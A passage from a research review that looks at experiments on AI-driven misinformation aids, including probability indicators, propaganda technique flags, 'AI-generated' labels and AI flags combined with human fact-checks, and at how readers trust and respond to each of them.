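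Percentages and simple verdicts did not differ significantly in how much they shifted opinions, but the trial couldn't show that they were equivalent. Participants found percentages more informative and were keener to use a system that gave them. The exact number had some influence only when the assessment was favourable. A 40% probability that a post was true had much the same effect as 5%, as if readers took anything below half to mean "false". One participant called a 60–40 split almost the same as 50–50.

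Every participant saw an indicator, so the experiment can't separate the indicator's effect from the effect of rating a post twice. The assistant was also never wrong, so the results can't show whether percentages protect readers from an AI's mistakes, which would be the main reason to prefer them.

### Technique flags and explanations

ClarifAI uses large language models to find propaganda in news articles and explain each finding. Its designers wanted the flags to prompt slow, analytical thinking rather than fast, intuitive thinking, a distinction they took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues (2024) report an online experiment in which the tool encouraged more critical reading, and they stress the value of the explanations. However, reading more critically is not the same as being better at discernment.

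Hoferer and colleagues measured a little more with their later tool. After each article, participants answered one open question and six questions about their thinking, based on Kahneman's work. Participants also tried to recognise propaganda without the tool's help, in passages that mixed propaganda with other statements. This is an improvement on tests made up only of manipulative statements, but the tool itself had identified the propaganda statements, so a reader who had learned to copy its mistakes would score well.

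In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to test what explanations contribute. Participants judged eight news items from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, first alone and then with an AI rating of how true each item was. The researchers simulated the AI so that it was wrong about two items, one true and one false. They randomly gave each participant one of three versions: the rating alone; the rating with a readability score and highlights on emotional language and claims worth checking; or the rating with a short written explanation.

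Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 alone to 0.82 with the AI, which scored 0.75 by itself, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. The journalists' accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.88 to 0.89. With written explanations, crowdworkers came close to the journalists' level, but with highlights a significant gap remained. This comparison is weak because there were only eight to ten journalists per version. Still, the highlights on emotional language were the closest thing in the experiment to a technique flag, and there was little sign that they helped readers judge truth.

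Both kinds of explanation increased crowdworkers' trust in the AI. On the two items the AI got wrong, crowdworkers followed it more often than the journalists did. Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, returned to the experiment and concluded that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance, and could make people overconfident. With written explanations, median accuracy was highest, but accuracy also varied most between people.

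Human experts also compiled the written explanations, partly from Snopes summaries, to imitate what an ideal AI system might one day produce. The best-performing version was therefore close to a fact-check labeled as AI output, and its success is better evidence for the value of fact-checkers' reasons than for the value of automated explanations.

### Origin labels

Platforms and lawmakers have favoured origin labels such as "AI-generated", partly because they worry about deception. In the experiments, these labels made readers doubt content without helping them judge it.

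The most direct evidence comes from two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024). In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. People had written half of the headlines and ChatGPT the other half. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered accuracy and sharing ratings by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the drop was about the same for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines mistakenly labelled as AI-generated also lost credibility. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings by 9.3 points. An AI label therefore makes readers somewhat more sceptical of any headline that carries it, but barely changes their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

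The second experiment investigated why. The label had no significant effect when participants learned that "AI-generated" meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from the journalist's sources. It did have an effect when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and the effect was similar when they got no definition. People seem to assume full automation when the label isn't explained. Neither experiment found that seeing AI labels reduced trust in the news generally.

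Images might be different, because a fabricated photograph can seem to prove that an event took place. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for a "false" label and 0.27 for "manipulated". The "AI-generated" label had no detectable effect on willingness to share, like or comment, while each of the other labels reduced sharing and liking. In the second experiment, a label that described the image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

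Every image in the experiments was misleading, so they couldn't show whether the same labels would make people doubt an honest AI-made illustration. Altay and Gilardi's results for true headlines suggest the labels would.

Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, seem to contradict these findings. They showed 1,018 Dutch adults one AI-generated image with a false claim about climate change or immigration. The post had no label, an AI label, a fact-checkers' label or a community note from other users. Overall, the four groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the image or how much they believed the claim. Average belief on a seven-point scale was 3.07 with no label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-checkers' label and 2.69 with the community note.

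But the experiment can't show what "made with AI" does by itself, because all three labels had the same text, which stated that AI had created the image and that the claim was misleading. Only the labels' source differed.

The lack of a significant effect is also less striking than it looks, because with about 250 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more. The three labels together lowered belief by roughly 0.16, somewhat less than the average of 0.21 to 0.25 for all labels in Wittenberg and colleagues' two experiments. A single test comparing everyone who saw a label with those who saw none would probably have been significant. Among people who saw the immigration posts, the community note did significantly reduce belief, from 3.31 to 2.56. This result comes from half of the sample and is one of several comparisons, so other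 researchers would need to replicate it before a designer relied on it.

### Why the results disagree

Four of these studies tested flags that rate whether a claim is true, and they differ in several respects at once.

| | How often the flag was right | Reasons given with it | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | 21 of 40 headlines, unsure about 15 | The model's own answer | Discernment | No gain |
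| Lu and colleagues | 75% of stories | None | Accuracy and, in the second experiment, discernment | Better when the flag was right, worse when wrong |
| Tang and colleagues | Always | Three short cues | Change in the rating of one post | Moved towards the flag |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 6 of 8 items | None, highlights or written reasons | Accuracy | Crowdworkers improved, journalists did not |

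The accuracy of the flags best explains the results. Readers followed flags to some extent in all four studies, so flags that were always right helped them and wrong ones misled them. Accuracy also explains most of the puzzle in DeVerna and colleagues' results, where GPT-3.5 caught 90% of false headlines but its fact-checks did not help readers overall. Half of the headlines were true, and GPT-3.5 confirmed only three of those 20, while the human fact-checks confirmed all of them. Almost all the benefit of the human fact-checks was on true headlines.

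Accuracy can't explain the results for false headlines, though. GPT-3.5 was right about 18 of them, yet belief in those headlines did not fall significantly. Human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either, so the cause may be the headlines themselves, or readers who had already made up their minds about them, rather than the AI. Tang and colleagues' participants changed their opinions far more, but they were rating health posts that attracted little partisan feeling, and they could revise an opinion they had just given.

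There is little evidence on how the wording of uncertainty affects readers. GPT-3.5's unsure answers often began by saying that a claim was possible. Readers may have taken this as mild support, which would explain why they became more inclined to believe the false headlines that got these answers. But there were only two such headlines, and something particular to either of them could have produced the result. The 13 true headlines with unsure answers showed no significant change. Tang and colleagues used no percentages between 40 and 60, so their study can't settle the matter. Together, the two studies suggest that a tool with no evidence should state plainly that nobody has checked the claim, and should not call it "possible" or show a figure near 50%.

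Whether the AI gave reasons explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. GPT-3.5's full written answers didn't help, while predictions without reasons changed people's judgements in both directions in Lu and colleagues' study. Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in opinion change between reasons about a post's content and reasons about its source and popularity. Written reasons did seem to help in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment, but those drew on human fact-checking. Reasons also made crowdworkers trust the AI more, which is useful only when the AI is right. An explanation from the model that gave the verdict doesn't give readers an independent way to notice a mistake.

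Some positive results look better than they are because of the outcomes the studies measured. Studies that show readers only misleading posts, or only flags that are always right, can't detect the harm that DeVerna and colleagues found for true headlines. In most of these trials, sharing also changed less than belief. In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, correct predictions improved people's judgements but changed their willingness to share by no more than about three points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. In Altay and Gilardi's control group, people rated true headlines 1.3 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale, but were slightly more willing to share the false ones. People share things for reasons other than believing them, and even the human fact-checks in DeVerna and colleagues' trial improved discernment in sharing half as much as discernment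 in belief.

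## Flags joined to a fact-check

Human fact-checks did far better than AI verdicts in DeVerna and colleagues' trial, but the trial can't show how much a fact-check adds to a flag, or a flag to a fact-check. Measuring that takes four groups, which see only a flag, only a fact-check, both, or neither.

Most experiments on combined designs leave out at least one of these groups. Several also replace one of the parts with a substitute, such as a context panel instead of a fact-check, or a warning that the researchers wrote instead of an automated flag. (The alert to fact-checkers is the one design that needs no such experiment, because its readers see only the human finding.)

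### Putting the fact-checkers' reasons inside the flag

When a flag only links to a fact-check, readers have to open another page to learn why fact-checkers dispute the claim, and many never do. Barman and Colan (2023), in *Does Explanation Matter?*, tried copying the reasons into the flag. They showed 348 Americans ten headlines about Covid-19, laid out as social media posts. Three true headlines and two false ones had no flag. Two other false headlines carried a notice that a fact-checker disputed the claim. The last three, also false, carried the same notice with a passage from the fact-checking site explaining why the claim was wrong, and a link to the site. Participants rated each headline from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how likely they were to share it. They also rated how much they trusted each flag.

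People believed flagged false headlines less than unflagged ones and were less willing to share them. Adding an explanation to the flag didn't lower belief further. People rated headlines with an explanation as slightly more accurate than those with only the notice, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Willingness to share was about the same for both. The one clear benefit of the explanation was that people trusted the flag more.

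The experiment is a weak test of the explanations because each headline apparently appeared in only one version. Two headlines carried the bare flag and three carried the flag with reasons, so one unusually plausible hoax among those three could have hidden a real benefit. All the flagged headlines were false, so the experiment couldn't test whether reasons help readers recognise a mistaken flag. Nobody saw the fact-checkers' reasons without the flag.

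The bare notice already told readers that a fact-checker disputed the claim, so Barman and Colan measured the effect of adding reasons to a human verdict. A technique flag contains no verdict, so adding a fact-check would give readers much more new information and could have a larger effect.

The further right participants placed themselves politically, the more accurate they tended to find the false headlines. The correlation was 0.21 for headlines with no flag, 0.39 for those with the bare flag and 0.25 for those with the explanation. Conservatives may have dismissed an unexplained verdict but given some weight to the reasons for it, though differences between the headlines could also have produced this pattern.

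### The Zurich experiment

Hoferer and colleagues ran the fullest test of technique flags combined with further information about a claim, though that information came from the extension's AI-written context panel and not from fact-checkers.

The panel filters out unreliable sites to avoid sending readers back to the outlet that started a false story. The filter works by outlet, so a false claim on an unlisted site can still appear in the summary.

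The researchers recruited 506 native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and excluded people with a background in media or political studies. They randomly assigned the participants to five groups.

| Group | What its members did in the first session | First session | Returned a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Read Article 2 | 100 | 82 |
| Technique list | Read definitions and examples of the 14 techniques, then Article 2 | 103 | 86 |
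| Flags and explanations | Read Article 1 with the tool, then Article 2 without it | 102 | 81 |
| Flags and context | The same, with context in place of explanations | 101 | 87 |
| Flags, explanations and context | The same, with both | 100 | 88 |

After each article, participants rated how critically they had been thinking. While they had the tool, all three tool groups rated themselves higher than the group with no help. The gains, roughly calculated from the published test statistics, were 0.33 standard deviations for flags with explanations, 0.28 for flags with context and 0.52 for flags with both. Only the last would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

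The group given explanations and context did about 0.2 standard deviations better than the group given explanations alone, a plausible benefit from a context panel. But the differences among the three tool groups were not significant, and with about 100 people in each, the trial was too small to determine whether the context helped.

A bigger problem is that the tool groups rated their thinking about Article 1, while the other two groups rated their thinking about Article 2. The articles were matched for reading difficulty, but equally difficult articles can differ a lot in how much suspicion they arouse. If Article 1 aroused more suspicion, the tool would have looked helpful even if it did nothing.

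When the tool groups went on to read Article 2 without the tool, their ratings dropped sharply, and Hoferer and colleagues concluded that people had used the tool as a "crutch". That may be right, but a less provocative second article would also have produced a drop. Nobody read Article 1 without the tool, so both the gain and the loss depend on comparing one article with another. A sixth group that read Article 1 unaided would have separated the tool's effect from the difference between the articles. The gain is still believable because it agrees with the earlier experiment on ClarifAI. Hoferer and colleagues add that the tool made people put more effort into the article, so some of the gain may come from extra attention rather than from the information the tool provided.

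The comparison on Article 2 is much easier to interpret because everyone read the same text without help. The five groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so neither one session with the tool nor the technique list had a detectable benefit even a few minutes later.

The experiment also tested whether participants could identify propagandistic statements. The tool groups reported being more aware of propaganda but did no better than the others on this test, so self-reports alone would have made the tools look successful.

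A week later, 424 of the 506 participants (84%) returned and read Article 3 without help. No group's ratings had changed significantly since Article 2, and the groups were again similar, except that the group that had seen flags with context rated itself about 0.33 standard deviations higher than the group that had never had help (p = 0.033). With ten possible comparisons between groups, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the group that had seen both context and explanations had no such advantage. The researchers also note that Prolific participants work for money and may have had little interest in becoming better readers, unlike people who choose to install such a tool.

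A designer of a paired tool would need results from a group that saw the context without the flags and a group that saw a human fact-check, but the experiment had neither. It also didn't measure whether people believed the articles' claims.

### When AI delivers the fact-check

Readers who distrust AI might discount a fact-check that software has retrieved for them. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, tested this in three online experiments with 3,978 participants. They compared fact-checks described as human work with fact-checks described as AI-assisted. The AI-assisted versions simulated either AI writing the whole fact-check or AI automatically retrieving one that people had written.

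The fact-checks improved discernment even when readers knew AI was involved, and even among readers who had not viewed AI favourably beforehand. In some cases, Republicans perceived less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI was involved. Neither human nor AI-generated fact-checks changed how people felt about the politicians concerned or how competent they thought the politicians were.

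These results support the retrieval design, since a tool can be open about the AI's role without losing the benefit of the fact-check. But because the researchers simulated the retrieval, the experiments measured how people reacted to a description of AI, not how well a real retrieval system performs. The experiments also had no separate flag, so they don't show whether adding one would help.

A live system can go wrong in ways that a simulation can't. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Chatbots*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used a live system in two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. In the first experiment, each person judged eight headlines, balanced between true and false and between left and right.

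The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1 with live web search. It began every answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and was told to cite at least three sources, including one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes where possible. Some answers could therefore include a human fact-checker's finding, but the AI always gave the verdict. The researchers made a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each limited to news sites with that slant and told to express the matching outlook. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

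Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, regardless of the chatbot's political leaning. That leaning mattered only for true headlines far from the participant's own views, where trust rose less if the chatbot's views also seemed distant. Trust also shifted when the chatbot was inconclusive or wrong, and participants followed its mistaken verdicts even though they could open sources and ask as many follow-up questions as they liked.

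Nobody rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The design also can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of the sources. That comparison matters most for a paired tool, because the flag is the verdict and the fact-checkers' findings are among the sources.

He et al. also discuss earlier research on the implied truth effect, in which people take unlabeled false posts to be true because other posts have labels. This effect may have made the flags in Barman and Colan's experiment look more effective than they were, because the experiment compared flagged headlines with unflagged false ones that the same people saw in the same session. A tool that pairs flags with fact-checks could cause this problem in two ways. Readers might take unflagged posts to be true, and once they are used to fact-checks, they might assume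 that a flagged claim without one has been checked and not refuted.

Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), in *Verify as You Go*, describe Aletheia, a browser extension whose design comes closer to pairing. A reader enters a claim, and the extension returns an AI verdict with a confidence score and an explanation. A separate feed lists recent fact-checks by human organisations, but it isn't tied to the reader's claim. Someone who enters the sentence about nitrate would see whatever fact-checkers had published lately, which is unlikely to be about tap water.

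The 250 people who evaluated Aletheia watched a video about its features and rated them from 1 to 5. The verdicts averaged 4.00, the discussion forum 3.98 and the feed of fact-checks 3.99. Such similar scores for three different features suggest general goodwill more than a considered judgement of each. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone became better at telling true claims from false ones.

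The technical tests of Aletheia are more informative about pairing than the user ratings. On claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Aletheia had an F1 score of 0.85 for true claims and 0.83 for false ones. Without web search, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Aletheia blocks 1,044 unreliable sites but, judging by the published method, not fact-checkers' sites, so its searches may often have found PolitiFact's own ruling. If so, much of its accuracy came from finding human fact-checks, and showing readers the fact-check itself, with the organisation's name and evidence, would be better than showing them an AI verdict based on it.

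Many researchers also treat AI and human fact-checkers as alternatives. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes a two-country experiment in which posts had a fact-check by an AI system, a fact-check by a person, or none. This design can compare the two kinds of fact-checker but can't measure their combined effect.

### When the flag and the human verdict disagree

A paired tool will sometimes flag a sentence that fact-checkers have found to be true. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, offer some evidence on whether readers then follow the tool or the fact-checkers. Their earlier experiments showed AI predictions alongside the opinions of ordinary people, and the new ones added an expert.

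The participants, American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each judged 16 health headlines as real or fake. Half the headlines were true. Beside each headline, they saw the judgements of several earlier participants and of one "expert", marked with a graduation cap. Some also saw an AI prediction. The researchers had made up the expert judgements and set them to be right half the time, which participants learned only at the end.

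In the first experiment (201 people), the expert claimed to have health expertise, and the AI was always right. Adding the AI prediction raised discernment by 1.04 standard deviations, a very large effect. In the second (208 people), participants believed that the researchers had verified the experts' qualifications, and the increase was 1.15 standard deviations.

The cases where the AI and the expert were both right are the closest to a flag that agrees with a fact-check. In these cases, adding the AI prediction to the expert's verdict still raised discernment, by 0.66 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second. Willingness to share changed less, and how well people's sharing distinguished true headlines from false ones did not improve significantly in either experiment.

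The third experiment (373 people) used AI that made mistakes. Predictions that were right 80% of the time raised discernment by 0.37 standard deviations, while predictions that were right 55% of the time didn't raise it. Based on the published gains from right predictions and losses from wrong ones, the AI had to be right about 61 to 64% of the time to do more good than harm. The break-even point was between 55% and 68% in the researchers' earlier experiments, which had no expert, so adding a human verdict apparently gave readers little extra protection from the AI's mistakes.

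Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how much the expert and the AI each affected the chance of a correct judgement. Converting its coefficients for the third experiment into percentages gives these estimates:

| Expert's verdict | No AI prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 73% | 35% |
| Wrong | 52% | 66% | 28% |

With a correct expert and no AI, readers were right about 60% of the time. With a correct expert and a wrong AI prediction, they were right about 35% of the time, worse than guessing. These figures are approximate because they come from a model in which the AI has the same effect whatever the expert says. Still, the effect of a wrong prediction was more than three times as large as the effect of a correct expert.

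A real fact-check should hold up better than the expert's verdict did here, because the expert was a stranger who gave no reasons or evidence, and people were judging claims they knew little about. Verified qualifications roughly doubled the expert's influence in the second experiment, but it remained smaller than the AI's. No group saw a reasoned finding from a named organisation, and the analysis included no group that saw the AI prediction without the expert. Still, designers shouldn't assume that readers will disregard a mistaken flag because the correct finding is next to it. It is safer to switch off any automated verdict that contradicts the fact-check.

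### A warning before and a correction after

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) came closest to having the four groups that a test of pairing requires. The researchers ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read an article, written largely by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the article's influence by comparing these ratings with those of people who had read a harmless text.

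The first experiment (603 people) tested three short texts: a 174-word warning that AI-generated information can be biased or invented, ChatGPT's own notice that it can make mistakes, and a passage praising AI. None of them significantly changed the article's influence, although the 174-word warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general.

In the second experiment (620 people), the article contained seven misleading arguments, some backed by invented professors and statistics. One group read a longer, 301-word warning about AI before the article. Another read a 77-word correction afterwards, which stated that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading and the evidence largely incorrect, and listed the main criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the warning and the correction, and a fourth read only the article.

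| What people read with the article | Reduction in the article's influence, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Warning before | 0.25 (could be chance) |
| Correction after | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The researchers reported the first two figures, and the third is calculated from their test statistics. By the same calculation, the article alone shifted opinions by about 0.85 standard deviations. Only the group given both texts ended up with opinions that the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the article, and they concluded that the combination had eliminated the article's influence.

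"Eliminated" is a little strong, because a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations remained between the group given both texts and the group that read only the harmless text. With about 100 people per group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a gap of that size from zero. A more cautious reading is that the combination removed about three-quarters of the article's influence, while the correction alone removed less than half.

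The warning and the correction together had an effect of 0.65, close to the sum of their separate effects (0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61), so there is no sign that they strengthened each other. Adding the correction to the warning increased the effect by about 0.39, while adding the warning to the correction increased it by about 0.28, which was only just significant.

Spearing and colleagues suspect that the warning failed without the correction because people became wary of the source but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments. The correction supplied that knowledge. A technique flag could easily fail in the same way. Someone who sees "Cowardly bureaucrats" marked as name calling has a reason to be careful, but still doesn't know how much the nitrate rose.

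Two earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) had people read misinformation about invented news events, then attacked the credibility of its source. According to Spearing and colleagues, attacking the source and correcting the content together was particularly effective.

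How much of this applies to automated flags is uncertain. The warning was a 301-word essay that participants had to stay on for a minimum time, whereas a flag is a few words that a reader can ignore. The short notice in the first experiment was much more like a flag, and it had no effect. The warning was also the same for anything made with AI, so it was more like an origin label than a technique flag, which points to specific phrases in a text.

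Participants read the warning before the article and the correction after it, whereas a paired tool displays everything alongside the text. The correction was also short, named no fact-checking organisation and didn't answer each argument. A detailed fact-check would probably have a larger effect, which might leave less for a flag to add.

Another limitation is that every version of the persuasive article was misleading. The combination might have lowered people's belief in a sound article about economics just as much.

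### What the meta-analyses compare

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, has published two meta-analyses on labels and what it calls corrective information. The 2026 meta-analysis combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, all on misinformation made with generative AI. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, corrective information given in advance was the most consistently effective remedy. Labels modestly reduced the credibility of misinformation on average, but the results varied so much that the report advises against relying on labels alone.

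This does not show that fact-checks work better than flags. Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), explain in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that corrective information here means brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. They put the effects at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. These measures belong with prebunking because none of them gives people information about the particular claim they are about to read.

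Spearing and colleagues' warning was an intervention of this kind, and its effect of 0.25 falls inside the panel's range. That makes it more likely that the warning had a small real effect that their experiment was too small to confirm. The similarity also means that the meta-analysis, despite its many participants, shows little about the value of a fact-check. Its labels include both notices that content is AI-generated and notices that it may be misleading, which helps to explain why their effects vary so much. Most of the studies come from the United States and Western Europe. The reported benefits are reductions in the credibility of misinformation, so some of them could reflect general scepticism.

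The panel's earlier meta-analysis, *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), is more relevant here. It combined 43 studies from 18 papers published by the end of 2022. Its corrective information consisted of factual corrections from organisations, platforms or other users, and its labels were mostly notices that a post was disputed or false. On average, labels improved people's judgement of misinformation by 0.72 standard deviations and corrections improved it by 0.55.

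This evidence doesn't show that labels work better than corrections. The margins of error overlap widely, at 0.38 to 1.05 for labels and 0.36 to 0.74 for corrections. The effects of individual labels ranged from 0.09 to 2.88, and only about a quarter of the label studies were randomised trials, compared with four-fifths of the correction studies. Labels that combined text with a warning sign, which are the most like a typical flag, had an average effect of only 0.22.

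Corrections that set out the facts worked better than simple rebuttals, which supports showing readers a fact-checker's evidence as well as the verdict. *Platform Responses to Misinformation* also states that combining labels with corrective information can be more effective than either alone. The paper cites only one study for this, so the claim doesn't rest on all 43 studies behind the paper.

### What pairing adds

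The table lists the experiments and evaluations of combined designs. The last column gives the groups or items that would be needed to measure each part's contribution.

| Study | Design | What the researchers compared | Result for the combination | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman and Colan | Linked flag with the fact-checkers' reasons inside it | No flag, flag, flag with reasons | Belief no lower than with the flag alone, but more trust in the flag | Reasons without a flag, flags on true headlines |
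| Hoferer and colleagues | Technique flags with a context panel | No help, technique list, and flags with explanations, context or both | Higher self-rated critical thinking during use, no gain afterwards | Context without flags, any human fact-check, Article 1 without the tool |
| Chae and Tewksbury | Retrieved fact-check (simulated) | Fact-checks described as human or AI-assisted | Better discernment even when readers knew of the AI | A separate flag |
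| He and colleagues | AI verdict with sources, some of them fact-checks | Ratings before and after using a chatbot | Trust followed the verdict, right or wrong | Verdict alone, sources alone, no chatbot |
| Sallami and Aïmeur | AI verdict with a feed of unrelated fact-checks | Nothing (one version only) | Favourable ratings | Any comparison group, any test of judgement |
| Lu and colleagues | AI verdict beside an invented expert's verdict | Expert alone, expert with AI | Better discernment when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong | AI alone, a fact-check with evidence |
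| Spearing and colleagues | Prior warning with a later correction | Neither, warning, correction, both | Both together reduced the article's influence more than either alone | An automated flag, accurate articles |

The evidence for adding a fact-check to a flag is fairly good. In the only experiment with all four groups, a specific correction reduced an article's influence by 0.39 standard deviations beyond the effect of a warning alone. Human fact-checks also improve discernment without a flag, and Chae and Tewksbury's results suggest they still do when AI retrieves them.

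The case for adding a flag to a fact-check is weaker. In an experiment with no accurate articles, a long warning about AI added about 0.28 standard deviations to the effect of a brief correction. AI verdicts that were never wrong added about 0.67 to the effect of an expert's correct but unexplained verdict, but the same experiments suggest that a wrong AI verdict can do more harm than a correct expert can undo. None of these studies showed readers a technique flag together with a human fact-check, so the gain from that pairing is unknown. A team that has a matching fact-check has good reason to show it, but would need to run its own trial to find out whether highlighting the loaded words beside it helps.

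## Whether readers trust, open and use the fact-checks

Most experiments on combined designs put the fact-check on the screen, where participants could hardly miss it. Someone using a real tool may distrust the fact-checkers, not open the link, or read the finding and still believe the claim. Studies need to measure trust, opening and effect separately because one can occur without the others. People who say they distrust fact-checkers often believe a headline less when it is flagged, and some people share a false claim less after merely learning that a fact-check of it exists.

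### Which source readers trust

In a paired tool, software finds and delivers the fact-check, so readers' feelings about AI could affect how they judge the fact-checkers' work. Chae and Tewksbury's experiments suggest that AI's involvement does little harm. Other researchers have tried to explain reactions to AI with the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a message by their general ideas about machines rather than by how well the particular system works. The shortcut can favour AI, since people may assume that a machine is more objective and precise than a person, but it can also count against AI if they assume that a machine lacks human judgement.

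In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both assumptions on 291 American adults, who saw headlines laid out as social media posts. Some participants were told that an AI system had fact-checked the posts, and others that people had. The fact-checks cited evidence against the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation. On average, participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally, because the favourable and unfavourable assumptions about machines cancelled out. But with about 145 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.33 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest preference for either.

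According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted AI more to scan posts for red flags and people more to piece together evidence. Readers understood explanations based on evidence better than those based on wording, but the evidence-based ones also made them more likely to think a machine lacks human judgement.

A paired tool divides the work in the same way, with software marking the wording and people examining the evidence. Readers should find that natural, but because they credit AI with spotting the telltale signs of a false story, they may rely on a technique flag to judge whether a story is false, which it can't settle. Their doubts about AI's handling of evidence may also be out of date. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, argues that AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence from many sources.

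In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) had 480 participants read fact-checks attributed to a person, an AI system, or the two working together. Participants rated fact-checks attributed to AI lower in quality than those attributed to a person, and had less favourable attitudes towards them. Attributing fact-checks to human–AI collaboration raised their perceived quality.

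In an experiment published in 2023, researchers showed 645 people political fact-checks labelled as the work of human experts, AI, a crowd, or experts and AI together. Average credibility ratings were almost the same for AI (3.89), experts (3.86) and the combination (3.84), and lower for the crowd (3.66). Only the gap between AI and the crowd was statistically significant. People's political loyalties biased their judgement of a fact-check's credibility. The AI and crowd labels reduced this bias, but it remained when the label named human experts, with or without AI.

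A combined label can therefore improve the average rating without persuading the readers who dislike the finding. Designers shouldn't try to solve this by crediting the finding to AI, because in a paired tool human fact-checkers made it and readers should know that. Designers can respond by measuring trust separately for readers whose side the fact-check contradicts.

In a March 2022 survey of 1,003 American adults, respondents rated fact-checking labels from professionals as more effective than labels from algorithms or other users (Jia and Lee, 2024, *Journalistic interventions matter*). On a seven-point scale, labels from independent fact-checkers averaged 4.24, news organisations 4.12, algorithms 4.02 and other users 3.88. The gap between fact-checkers and algorithms was statistically significant but small, at about 0.16 standard deviations. The survey predates ChatGPT, so respondents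 understood "algorithm" differently from how readers now understand "AI". It also measured opinions about labels, which may not match the labels' effects. According to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), the experimental evidence on whether a label's source changes its effect is mixed.

Readers' trust may depend more on whether a fact-check gives reasons than on its source. Liao and colleagues' participants preferred some explanation to none, and Barman and Colan's participants trusted a flag more when it included the fact-checkers' reasons. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that even crowd-written notes earned slightly more trust than a bare expert flag when they explained what was wrong with a post (0.63 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1).

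### How Republicans respond to AI and human labels

In Jia and Lee's survey, party explained about six times as much of the variation in people's ratings of the labels as the label's source did. Republicans rated every kind of label lower than Democrats did, and people with more trust in the news media rated all the labels higher.

Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, tested behaviour in a simulated feed. The 1,450 Republican participants saw fictional posts endorsing real, mostly false statements by Donald Trump. Posts carried a label from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users, or no label. Participants could react to the posts, repost them or comment.

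Labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%, and helped participants distinguish true posts from false ones. AI labels worked best, while labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. This is consistent with the 2023 experiment and with Chae and Tewksbury's work, in which Republicans perceived less bias when AI was involved.

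The result is awkward for paired tools, whose main asset is the human finding. But the average effect was only about 3% of the starting level, and engagement is an ambiguous measure, because a comment can be an objection. Hegemann also analysed only the 1,209 participants who engaged with at least some posts. A 2020 study found that AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes to AI may have changed in five years and may change again, so a team shouldn't build a tool around one party's present view of AI.

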